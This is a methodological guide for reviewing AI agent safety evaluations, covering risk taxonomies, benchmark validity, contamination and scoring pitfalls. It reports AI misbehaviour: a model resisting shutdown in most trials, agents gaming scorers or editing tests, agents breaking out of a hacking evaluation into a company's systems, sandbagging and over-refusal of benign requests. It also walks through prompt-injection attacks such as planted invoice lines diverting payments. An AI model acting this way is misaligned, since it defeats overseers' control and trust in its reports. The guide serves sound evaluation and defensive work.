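The usual starting point for securing an application is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 in response to real incidents and mapped it to a standard for scoring the severity of AI vulnerabilities. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a reference page from a finance-industry software foundation, labels it the 2026 edition. The list includes goal hijacking, supply-chain weaknesses, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and the exploitation of people's trust in an agent. Few of the benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue involve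 that last risk, because most include no human to deceive.

The OWASP list is coarse in places. Its tenth entry, "Rogue Agents", covers loss of control and emergent unsafe behaviour, according to a summary by felipepenha. Li and colleagues divide similar behaviour into two categories, which together have ten benchmarks. The OWASP list also has no obvious place for a user who openly asks an agent to commit fraud, because it is about protecting applications.

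MITRE ATLAS is more useful for checking how an attacker might proceed. It is a catalogue of tactics and techniques used against AI systems, with case studies, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw to these techniques to find the ones that attackers depended on most. ATLAS also grades the strength of the evidence for a technique. The first grade, "feasible", means that someone has made the technique work in a research setting. Because ATLAS focuses on attackers, it is a poor guide to harm that happens without one, such as an agent falsifying records to meet a target.

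A claim to cover ATLAS means little without a version number, because the number of techniques changes between versions. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques in version 5.0.0. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 in version 5.1.0, from November 2025, and mentions a version 5.4.0 from February 2026. Many of the techniques concern machine learning in general, so an agent evaluation doesn't need to test them all.

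Academic taxonomies are better at separating known threats from tested ones. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes each threat by four linked features: the part of the system affected, the boundary the attack crosses, the security property it violates, and the kinds of agent system in which researchers have tested it. For example, a poisoned web page might cross the boundary between agent and tool, corrupt the agent's planning and cause an unauthorised payment. If researchers had tested this attack only on single agents, the fourth feature would list only single-agent systems.

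Baek and colleagues drew their threats from 66 studies, then examined 22 that had tested attacks and released code, data or other materials. Most of those tests concerned prompts, memory and tools in single agents. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues reviewed 274 papers for *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) and likewise found that benchmarks mostly cover user queries and tool responses, with little on messages between agents. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that multi-agent risks have the most benchmarks, partly because they counted different things. A benchmark on whether agents collude on prices, for example, may not test whether one agent can plant instructions in a message to another. Baek and colleagues leave out general alignment failures that no attacker could exploit, so their taxonomy suits security claims better than claims about an agent's own tendencies.

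A fourth approach is to take the risk categories from rules the deployer must follow. DTap derived more than 300 categories from over 60 policies and regulations, arguing that a few goals chosen ad hoc can bias an evaluation and miss risks that matter to businesses. This approach suits a compliance review, but it will miss harms that no policy has yet addressed. It also spreads tests thinly, since 3,876 attack tasks across more than 300 categories average fewer than 13 per category.

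A report can use any of these lists superficially by claiming to cover a category after running only one test. The count in each cell lets reviewers see when this happens.

### The case for a narrow evaluation

An evaluation doesn't have to cover every risk. Testers with money for 400 tests can run 40 in each of ten categories, or use all 400 to check whether an outsider can divert a supplier's payment. The second plan gives them enough tests to vary the invoice, the user's request, the position of the planted text and the attacker's story. It is the better plan for a company whose main worry is payment fraud.

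Shutdown Resistance, one of the benchmarks in the catalogue, focuses on whether models subvert attempts to switch them off. It ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and Grok 4 resisted in 97% of its trials. The result is valuable, and reviewers should not mark the benchmark down because it doesn't test prompt injection.

A developer might choose a narrow test because its agent passes it. A reviewer can ask why the testers chose this risk, which others they tried, and whether they fixed the scope before seeing results. The report should also list relevant risks it did not test. For example, it might say, "We tested payment diversion through email, but not attachments, memory or harmful requests from staff." Readers can then look for other evaluations that cover the untested risks, and combine several narrow evaluations in one matrix if they all tested the same version of the agent.

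### Whether one safety score can replace another

Buyers often want to rank models by a single number. Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of benchmark affects such a ranking. Their main comparison uses the 18 models with results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. AgentDojo covered only five models, too few for a useful comparison.

The rankings differed, and not only for Llama 3.1 8B, which had opposite results on AgentHarm and InjecAgent. GPT-4.1-nano had the best InjecAgent score of the 18 models but came 13th on AgentHarm. Chance in the choice of test items probably doesn't explain the differences, because resampling the items barely changed each benchmark's ranking. Li and colleagues also found little agreement between benchmarks in their own test of twelve models.

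An early result had suggested something more interesting than disagreement. Wang and colleagues compared models by *rank correlation*, which is +1 when two tests put models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and around 0 when they are unrelated. With no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge *specificity*, the share of harmless transcripts that a model correctly labels safe. This looked like a trade-off, in which the models that best avoided harmful tasks also raised the most false alarms. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

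Seven models were too few to establish a trade-off. Even when two rankings are unrelated, their rank correlation ρ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n models, which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. All 18 models are still too few to settle the question, since removing a single developer's models changed the correlation to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

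They also asked whether safety scores mostly reflect general knowledge, which they measured with two question-and-answer tests, MMLU and GPQA. The answer depended on the scoring formula. R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe transcripts, correlated with MMLU at +0.71. Specificity, computed from the same answers, correlated at only +0.16. A buyer who compares models by balanced accuracy might partly be choosing the more knowledgeable model.

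The clearest link was between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. Their correlation across 19 models was +0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, with a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97. InjecAgent and R-Judge showed no significant link with the jailbreak test. Since AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, their correlation supports using AgentHarm as a rough guide to other forms of misuse, but not as a measure of safety in general.

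Wang and colleagues call their analyses exploratory because they ran each model once per benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, not skill with tools. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, and the interval around the jailbreak result includes zero under some assumptions about the missing scores. Newer models may show different correlations. The disagreement in rankings is the strongest finding for a reviewer, because a few clear reversals are enough to show that one score cannot reliably replace another.

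### What "safe on benchmark X" permits one to say

A good score supports a statement about the behaviour that the benchmark sampled. For the four benchmarks that Wang and colleagues ran, that statement is narrower than the word "safe" suggests:

| Good score on | One may say | One may not say |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | It completed little of these harmful tasks | It refuses harmful requests |
| InjecAgent | It resisted these planted instructions when its output was valid | It is safe to let it read any email |
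| AgentDojo | It resisted these attacks in mock offices, banks and travel agencies | It will resist attacks written for this product |
| R-Judge | It recognised risks in stored transcripts | It behaves safely when it acts |

The AgentHarm row mentions completion and not refusal because a bungled fraud also raises the safety score.

### Questions for the reviewer

- How many distinct tests are there once you merge paraphrases and other variants?
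- Which cells of the matrix does the claim need, and how many tests does each contain?
- What share of all the tests falls in the two fullest cells, and does the overall rate mostly describe those?
- Which outside list of risks did you compare the report with, in which version, and does that list suit the claim?
- How many failures were there at each level of severity?
- If the evaluation is narrow, does it state what it left out, and did the testers fix its scope before seeing results?
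- Does anyone use the score as a substitute for a test of a different behaviour?

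## Where the tasks come from and whether they work

A coverage matrix counts every test, whether or not it is sound. The vendor in the earlier example reported three failures in 220 prompt-injection tests. That result would be much less reassuring if the vendor had trained its model on the same emails, or if the mock bank had been down for a third of the runs. Documentation often shows where the tests came from, but finding out whether they work usually requires the task files and a few runs.

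### A provenance record

Each test item needs a *provenance record* of who made the item, what happened to it afterwards and whether the developer trained on it. The table shows a completed record for the caterer's invoice.

| What to record | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Invoice adapted from a real one; planted line by a security tester | Experts, crowdworkers and models make different mistakes |
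| Filtering | Kept because at least one of three older models paid the attacker | Filtering changes the failure rate |
| Checker | A second tester did the task by hand | Authors overlook their own unstated assumptions |
| Version and date | Version 1.2, June 2026 | Repairs change scores, and older items have had longer to leak |
| Licence | Anyone may inspect, run and modify it | Outsiders may need permission to rerun or repair it |
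| Use in training | Not this item, but the developer trained on 40 emails from the same template | The agent may have learned the template |

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that experts take context for granted and leave setup requirements unstated. Crowdworkers left systematic patterns in SNLI and MNLI, two older tests of language understanding. A task based on a recorded incident is realistic, but a public account of the incident may give away the answer.

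Filtering test items can raise or lower the measured failure rate. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on GPT-5.2, describes a test set built around conversations that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. For a jailbreak test, it removed the examples on which all its models were consistently safe. Both choices make failures more common than in an unfiltered set, which is reasonable for tracking progress but misleading as an estimate of everyday risk. Filtering can also hide failures, for example if testers discard every case on which graders disagreed. The record should therefore state the rule for each filter and the number of items before and after it was applied.

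The same system card shows why the last row of the table matters. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 against instructions planted in simulated email and in the results of function calls, and it scored close to the maximum. But both test sets were splits of the data that OpenAI used for training. Even if the model never saw the exact test items, it had trained on items from the same source or template. OpenAI states that the results don't represent the model's ability to generalise to new attacks. A reviewer can accept that GPT-5.2 resists these known kinds of attack, but should reject any broader claim based on these results.

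OpenAI's test of compliance with policy on hacking requests used data that did not overlap with the training set. Practice varies within a single document, so the reviewer has to ask about training for each test separately.

### Tests written by models

A language model can write a thousand test cases for less than an expert would charge for ten. The cases can also be new ones that no earlier model has trained on.

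When a model writes the tests, the main danger is circularity. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that if the model writing the tests shares the biases of the model taking them, the tests will drift towards a narrow set of problems. Suppose the first model never produces a test with an instruction hidden in a spreadsheet's comments. A related model with similar training may be just as unprepared for that attack, and the tests won't reveal it. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend mixing models, training data, tool configurations and sampling settings, though they say this only limits the problem.

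Models also write unreliable answer keys. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a study of automated tests that language models wrote for software repairs. Only 9.21% of the test suites both accepted correct repairs and rejected incorrect ones. Model-written safety tests may do better, since checking a mock bank for one transfer is simpler than checking a software repair, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that they do.

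A model trained to refuse harmful requests may write mild attacks. If the same model then filters the cases and judges the results, neither has been checked independently. The report should give the name of the model that wrote the cases, the prompt it was given, the number of cases people checked by hand, and how many of those were faulty. If an expert checks 50 randomly chosen cases out of 1,000 and finds 10 faulty, about a fifth of the full set is probably faulty.

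### Contamination

*Contamination* means that test items or close variants were in the training data, or that the agent can find them during the test. It usually makes an agent look safer in an injection test, because the agent has learned to resist the particular emails in the test. In a test of dangerous ability, it makes the agent look more capable. Contamination therefore weakens a claim that a model *cannot* carry out a certain cyberattack less than a claim that it resists injection, because a model that failed even after seeing the answers would probably have failed without them.

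Agents with web access can contaminate a test while taking it. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that some agents taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, began to recognise the test after processing about 30 million tokens and searched for its specification. They also suspect, but haven't tested, that training on a benchmark's format can raise scores even if the model never sees the items. That would make contamination harder to rule out.

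There are four common checks, and each misses something.

Testers can keep a *private split*, a randomly chosen part of the test set that they never publish. If each part has several hundred items and an agent fails 2% of the public ones and 9% of the private ones, contamination is a likely explanation. A private split won't reveal training on sibling tasks, because that training would help the agent equally on both parts.

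A *canary string* is a unique random string that authors put in a benchmark's files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training. Testers can also check whether a model reproduces the string, which would be strong evidence that it trained on the files. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence that the model didn't train on the tasks, since someone may have copied them to a website without the string. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose also hiding such values in the test environment, in places that an honest agent has no reason to look. If a value appears in the agent's output, testers should not trust the agent's score.

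*Freshly written variants* keep the harm, route and tools but change the details. For the caterer's invoice, testers could change the supplier, the amount, the attacker's story and the position of the planted line. A much higher failure rate on the variants suggests that the agent had learned the originals. Changing details automatically takes less work but alters less of the task. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications, now generates its secrets when each run starts, so a model can't have memorised them, though it could still have read about the flaws.

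*Transcript searches* check whether the agent looked up answers instead of working them out. When OpenAI let models browse during a test of laboratory knowledge, it blocked results from a list of websites, ran a classifier over the transcripts to flag cheating, and reviewed every flagged run by hand. These searches can catch an agent opening a page of solutions, but not recalling a solution from training.

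### Public or private tests

Publishing a test set lets anyone check it for faults, but it also lets developers train models on it. Outsiders found most of the faults described below because they could read the task files. With a private set, readers have to trust whoever holds it, and a broken task can go unnoticed for years.

A reviewer should ask who can see a private task set. If the model's developer holds it, the developer can still train on it or on closely related tasks. An independent holder offers better protection, but testing a model on the developer's servers still sends the tasks to the developer. The holder should therefore have an agreement that bars the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them.

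Public task sets can stay in use long after they stop reflecting current threats. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, researchers used some early datasets for detecting network intrusions for more than a decade, although the data had become obsolete within two years. They suggest treating security benchmarks like a consumer price index, with a basket of tasks that changes as the threats do. Regular changes make it harder to compare scores from year to year, so they also suggest keeping a stable set alongside the changing one.

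A claim about resistance to attack is probably most convincing when an independent tester bases the headline figure on tasks it keeps private, except for a random sample that it publishes. Outsiders can use the sample to estimate how many of the tasks are broken. When the tester replaces the private tasks, it can publish the old ones for a full audit.

### Ten checks on the tasks

A task can have a clean origin and still not work. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist has ten items on task validity. The left column follows the wording in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, and the right column applies each item to the office assistant.

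| The checklist asks whether | Without this check |
|---|---|
| The testers specify the version of every tool | The payment tool rejects an outdated command, so the attack fails |
| External services stay available | The mail server limits requests, and the agent never reads the planted line |
| An outage stops the run or triggers proper error handling | The scorer counts the interrupted run as safe |
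| The testers clear all data between runs | A payment left over from an earlier run counts against this one |
| The agent has no access to the answers | The agent can read a file that lists the attacker's account |
| The setup stays the same over time | The owner of a live web page edits it, and the planted text disappears |
| Someone has verified the answer key | The key lists the caterer's real account as the attacker's |
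| Someone has verified that the task is solvable | The invoice has no account number, so no correct payment exists |
| A reference solver completes every task | Nobody notices when an update breaks one |
| The agent can't pass without doing the task | An agent that does nothing gets full marks |

Most of these faults have occurred in real benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues cite limits on requests that stopped agents from completing tasks in WebArena, a test of website use. KernelBench, a programming test, left correct answers in memory where agents could reach them. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, which lowered one leading agent's measured success rate on that section by 28 percentage points.

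The last check, recommended by Zhu and colleagues, is to examine outliers in pilot runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, they may have found a shortcut. They caught a fault in CVE-Bench this way. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes a fairly weak agent, based on GPT-4o, that kept succeeding at a complex attack. The task was to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the agent was contacting the server directly. Closing that route affected three tasks and cut success rates by up to 10%. For nine other tasks, the scorer had accepted a sign of an attack that could appear even when the attack never ran. Requiring agents to extract actual data cut success rates by up to 32.5%.

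A developer can answer the checklist in a few paragraphs, as *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does for a benchmark on improving published machine-learning models. It explains that people verified each starting environment, that agents have no access to the held-out test data, and that a pilot study exposed shortcuts that the final version removes. It also says that its main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

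### Do-nothing agents and reference solvers

An agent that does nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because an impossible task counts as passed if the database is left unchanged. Only 6% of the retail tasks are impossible. Running such an agent takes minutes, yet at least seven of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues audited had not reported results for a trivial agent. Their code repository, *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, announces a patch for the fault in τ-bench, so anyone citing a τ-bench score should give the version.

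In an injection test, a do-nothing agent is bound to have an attack success rate of 0%, because it never pays anyone. That is why the attack success rate needs a task completion rate beside it. Reviewers can ask for three scripted agents, none of which needs a language model:

| Scripted agent | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | No attack succeeds and no user task is complete | The scorer gives credit for inaction |
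| Does the user's task and ignores planted text | No attack succeeds and every user task is complete | The task is impossible or the scorer too strict |
| Obeys every planted instruction | Every attack succeeds | The attack can't work, or the scorer misses it |

The obedient script is the most useful one for checking a safety claim. If it fails to pay the attacker in 40 of 200 cases, a real agent that also doesn't pay in those 40 hasn't shown that it resists the attack.

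Reference solvers also catch *drift*, a change in outside software or websites that breaks a task after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used language models to audit Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The cheaper models agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted, with a kappa of 0.21 to 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The paper relied instead on rerunning the reference solvers. This won't catch a change that blocks only other valid solutions, but it is cheap enough to repeat before every evaluation.

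### Keeping the agent away from the internet and the scorer

An agent with live internet access may find the answers online, read pages that change between runs, or harm people who have nothing to do with the test. An agent that can access the scorer may change its own result. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could alter the tests and so score 100% without doing any of the work.

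That fault is common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. The auditor was looking for exploits, so its results show that cheating is possible, but not how often ordinary agents cheat. But agents sometimes cheat without being told to, and the paper cites METR's finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs. On four better-designed benchmarks, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%.

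In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a test environment has to be more secure than the target inside it, or breaking the environment may be easier than doing the task. They criticise current benchmarks for relying on the agent's good behaviour, and want barriers that work even if the agent tries to get around them. One of their proposals is to give an agent a budget of, say, $10,000 to attack the environment. If the agent fails, testers would treat the environment as secure enough for tasks that cost less than that to solve. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that this is no guarantee.

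Isolation makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a real office assistant uses the internet. Testers can restore much of that realism with saved copies of websites and mock services. A reviewer should ask for the network rules, a log of outgoing connections, and confirmation that the scorer runs on a separate machine after the agent has stopped.

### What audits have found

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. The line between the two kinds of validity is not always clear, and for a reviewer, finding a fault matters more than classifying it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the website that accompanies the paper, Zhu, Jin and colleagues give τ-bench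 full marks for task validity and count its do-nothing fault under outcome validity, but the paper uses that fault as an example of poor task validity.

Careful review before release can miss such faults. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had undergone human review, model-assisted auditing and tests for exploits, yet Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair. Of those 28, 57% had instructions that disagreed with the tests and 43% had drifted; some had both problems. The repairs moved agents by as many as three places in the ranking, although the overall order changed little.

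Models now do much of the auditing. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found defects in two benchmarks that experts had reviewed, and reports that having five models audit 50 complex tasks costs under $15. It stresses that experts still need to confirm the findings.

The ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues audited all measure ability rather than safety, as does Terminal-Bench. The best evidence on safety tests comes from Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, who used an automated auditor to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and in 42.2% of tasks from safety and alignment benchmarks, the highest share of any field. About half of the problems in safety benchmarks concerned scoring.

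The 42.2% is a rough figure. When the auditor examined Terminal-Bench, only 58% of its findings fully matched faults that the maintainers had separately decided to fix, though this probably understates the auditor's accuracy because the maintainers' list was incomplete. Agent benchmarks formed a separate category, with major faults in 20.6% of tasks, so many of the safety tasks may be for chatbots. The audit is a good reason to check a safety benchmark, but not to assume that two-fifths of its tasks are broken.

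The ten checks carry over to safety tests almost unchanged. But because a broken attack usually counts as safe behaviour, the developer has little reason to look into it. If a share *b* of the attacks could never have worked, and those cases otherwise resemble the rest, then

measured attack success rate = (1 − *b*) × true rate

If 30% of the attacks are broken, a measured rate of 7% corresponds to a true rate of 10%. This modest correction leaves a claim of "under 15%" true but makes a claim of "under 8%" false.

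If some tasks are broken, the testers should remove them and recalculate the score. Someone who hasn't seen the results should decide which tasks to remove, because anyone who has may be tempted to find fault with the ones the agent failed. If the testers can't say which tasks are broken, or won't release enough tasks for others to check, the result is inconclusive for any claim that depends on a precise rate. If one shortcut works on nearly every task, the score is invalid as a measure of the intended behaviour.

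### Questions for the reviewer

- Who or what wrote each item, who checked it, and how many items did each filter remove?
- Did the developer train on these items, or on others from the same source or template?
- If a model wrote the tests, how many did people check by hand, and how many of those were faulty?
- Which contamination checks did the testers run, and what did they find?
- If the test set is private, who holds it, and can an outsider inspect a random sample?
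- How do a do-nothing agent, a reference solver and a fully obedient agent score?
- When did the testers last rerun the reference solutions?
- Could the agent reach the internet, the answers or the scorer?
- How many tasks are broken, and does the claim survive without them?

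## Whether a low failure rate reflects safe behaviour

Even when every task works, a low failure rate can have causes other than safe behaviour. If the office assistant doesn't pay the attacker, it may have ignored the planted instruction, or it may have tried to obey and failed to navigate the bank's menus. The scorer records both runs as safe, but only ignoring the instruction is a reason to trust the assistant.

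| Why no harm occurred | What the transcript may show | Check that separates it from safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't carry out the harmful act | It starts on the attacker's task and then makes mistakes | Ask for the same steps for a legitimate reason |
| It never read the attack | The planted text appears in no tool output | Use a task that requires reading the text |
| It refuses almost everything | It declines ordinary requests too | Run ordinary tasks with no attack |
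| Its tools or harness failed | Error messages or rejected commands | Fix the fault and rerun |
| Its budget ran out | The run stops at a limit, mid-task | Rerun with a larger budget |
| It recognised the test | Its reasoning mentions an evaluation, or nothing at all | Compare with a more realistic version |

### Security through incompetence

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured how far attacks on web agents got. They planted instructions in working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. The attacker could only write posts, issues and comments, as a stranger could on the real sites. They built 84 cases by combining 21 attacker goals, two user tasks per site and two ways of planting the text.

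Evtimov and colleagues scored each case twice. A model judge decided whether the attack had diverted the agent from its user's task, and a fixed rule checked whether the attacker's goal had been reached by the end. Attacks diverted the agent in 16.7–85.7% of cases, depending on the model and harness, but reached the goal in only 0–16.7%, a pattern the researchers call "security through incompetence".

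They labelled the actions of a GPT-4o agent by hand to see what happened in between. In nearly half the cases, the agent's first action after meeting the attack served the attacker. Sometimes it later returned to the user's task, which is a form of resistance. Often it clicked on something irrelevant while its reasoning showed it was still trying to obey the attacker. Incompetence therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap.

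The models in WASP date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are less likely to fail partway through a multi-step task. In UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8 steps on the same budget. A company that relies on its agent being unable to finish an attack may lose that protection when it next upgrades the model.

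Reviewers should check whether a report quotes the rate at which attacks divert the agent or the rate at which the agent completes the attacker's goal. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives WASP's diversion rates of 16–86% as "attack success rates" and omits the much lower completion rates. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) deliberately counts every diversion as a successful attack, so an agent can't look safe just because it failed to finish the attacker's task. The completion rate is the better guide to the damage an agent would do today, but a more capable agent might do more, and the diversion rate better indicates that risk.

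An agent may also avoid the attack by luck. One of WASP's user tasks is to comment "we are working on it" on an issue, which an agent can do without reading the issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaced it with a task in which the right comment depends on whether the issue mentions critical data loss, so the agent has to read the text that contains the attack.

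### Counting only the cases in which harm was possible

If an agent can do harm only in cases where it has the necessary skill, then

measured failure rate = share of cases it could complete × failure rate in those cases

Suppose two office assistants each face 200 attacks. Testers first run a control to see which cases each assistant can complete. In the control, the user requests the same payment as in the attack, but for a legitimate reason.

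| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases it completes in the control | 80 | 190 |
| Successful attacks, all among those cases | 12 | 19 |
| Failure rate over all 200 cases | 6% | 9.5% |
| Failure rate over cases it can complete | 15% | 10% |

A looks safer over all 200 cases, and B looks safer once the testers exclude cases beyond each assistant's ability.

This second comparison can also mislead, because the exclusion leaves different cases for each assistant. A's 80 cases are probably the easier ones, such as payments that need a single tool call, and attacks may also succeed more often on these cases. Suppose B can complete all 80 as well, and 14 of its 19 failures fall among them. On the shared cases, B fails 17.5% of the time and A 15%, so B no longer has the lower failure rate. Testers should compare agents on the cases that both can complete, and also report the rate over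 all cases, which describes the risk from each system as it stands.

Testers should use separate control runs, without the attack, to judge whether an agent can carry out the harmful act. In an attacked run, an agent that notices the attack and stops work looks much like one that got stuck. If testers discard both as "unable", they exclude safe behaviour and inflate the failure rate. The control should use a harmless act with the same steps, since an agent may refuse to delete a project even when it is able to. One control run per case may not be enough, because an agent that completes a payment half the time will fail some control runs by chance.

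Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, which could explain a low attack success rate even if the safeguards were ineffective. OpenAI's July 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol includes a control for this. Automated attackers had found a jailbreak that worked across many hacking requests, and its success rate fell from 10.0% to 0% after OpenAI added safeguards. With the blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak barely affected the model's skill, so the 0% is good evidence that the safeguards stopped that particular attack.

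### Usefulness beside safety

Three measures show whether an agent is safe only because it does little. *Benign utility* is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. *Utility under attack* is the share of user tasks it completes when an attack is present. *Over-refusal* is the rate at which it declines legitimate requests, especially those that resemble harmful ones.

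In WASP, GPT-4o-mini's attack completion rate fell from 2.4% to 0% when testers moved it to a harness that gives web content the lowest priority among its instructions. This drop doesn't show that the agent became safer, because attacks diverted it in 53.6% of cases, up from 34.5%, and its utility under attack fell from 75.0% to 29.8%. By contrast, adding a warning about attacks to one GPT-4o agent's system prompt cut diversions from 32.1% to 16.7%, while its utility under attack rose from 82.1% to 86.9%.

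The ordinary tasks should be about as hard as the harmful ones. WASP's user tasks are as simple as upvoting a post, and GPT-4o-mini completed 75% of them under attack in WASP's original harness. It completed only 11% of longer tasks on the same two sites, with no attack. A reader who saw only the 75% might conclude that the model was able to carry out the attacker's goals, many of which take several steps. The number of ordinary tasks also matters. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) measures benign utility on WASP with 37 tasks, so each task moves the score by 2.7 percentage points.

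OpenAI's tests of biology requests show the problem with looking at safety alone. The tests scored the models' replies, not actions taken with tools, but the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness applies to agents.

| Model | Safe replies to the most dangerous requests | Benign requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

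GPT-5.4 has the best safety score but refuses three in ten benign requests. GPT-5.5 scores 0.3 percentage points lower on safety but answers far more of those requests. Whether moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe reply could do, and here that harm could be extreme.

### Separate scores or a joint score

Some benchmarks combine safety and usefulness in one number. ST-WebAgentBench, which tests web agents on business tasks, reports *completion under policy*, the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking any applicable policy. An agent that does nothing or often breaks policies can't score well, so this is a better single number for ranking agents than a safety rate alone.

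It also hides the information that a safety reviewer most needs, as an invented example with 100 tasks shows:

| Outcome | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no violation | 60 | 60 |
| Completed, with a violation | 0 | 30 |
| Not completed, no violation | 40 | 2 |
| Not completed, with a violation | 0 | 8 |

Both agents score 60%, but C broke no policies and D broke them in 38 tasks. In eight of those, D did damage and also failed the task, which the joint score counts the same as a harmless failure. The reviewer should ask for all four counts, because the joint score can be computed from them but not the other way around. Most of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued measure only safety, so they would not supply these counts.

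### Harness faults and exhausted budgets

A faulty harness can make a model look cautious. Evtimov and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 kept failing in one of their harnesses, and the transcripts showed that it wasn't writing its actions in the required format. They excluded o1's results in that harness. If they had kept them, o1 would have looked resistant to attacks whose instructions it couldn't carry out. In a different harness, attacks diverted o1 in up to 85.7% of cases, the highest rate in the study.

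A token limit can also lower the measured attack success rate without making the agent safer. *Heads of Security* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, stops any AgentDojo run that exceeds 12,288 tokens and scores both the user's task and the attacker's task as failed. It reduces this problem by excluding user tasks that could exceed the limit on the undefended model. But an attack can still lengthen a run by giving the agent extra work, so a reviewer should ask how many attacked runs hit the limit.

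In AISI's tests of hacking ability, the tenfold budget increase that improved performance by up to 59% was from 10 million to 100 million tokens. AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, the 32-step company network and a 7-step industrial control system, and the operator needed no particular skill to get the gain. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget:

steps completed ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

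Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds about *b* steps. If a model averaged 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 15 with 100 million, the same trend would give 20 with a billion. The trend might not continue that far, but UK AISI observed no plateau within the range it tested.

Such a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. To support the claim that the model cannot complete the attack, testers would need to show that its performance had levelled off at a budget larger than any available to the attacker in the threat model. Even then, the result would apply only to that model. In AISI's original tests, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 describes later AISI tests in which that model finished a 32-step company network attack in one of ten attempts.

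A model may also fail before it reaches the skill being tested. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the industrial network, but UK AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office-computing sections. Testers can check whether a model has the skill by starting some runs after the point where it gets stuck.

OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI the version of GPT-5.5 it planned to release and another trained to refuse fewer hacking requests, so that testers could separate refusal from inability. When the release version refused a request, CAISI's experts switched to the other one. A report that a model "failed" a dangerous task should state whether the testers had a version trained to refuse less and how many of the failures were refusals.

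### When the agent recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. An aware model may deliberately underperform, which is called *sandbagging*, or behave better than it would in real use.

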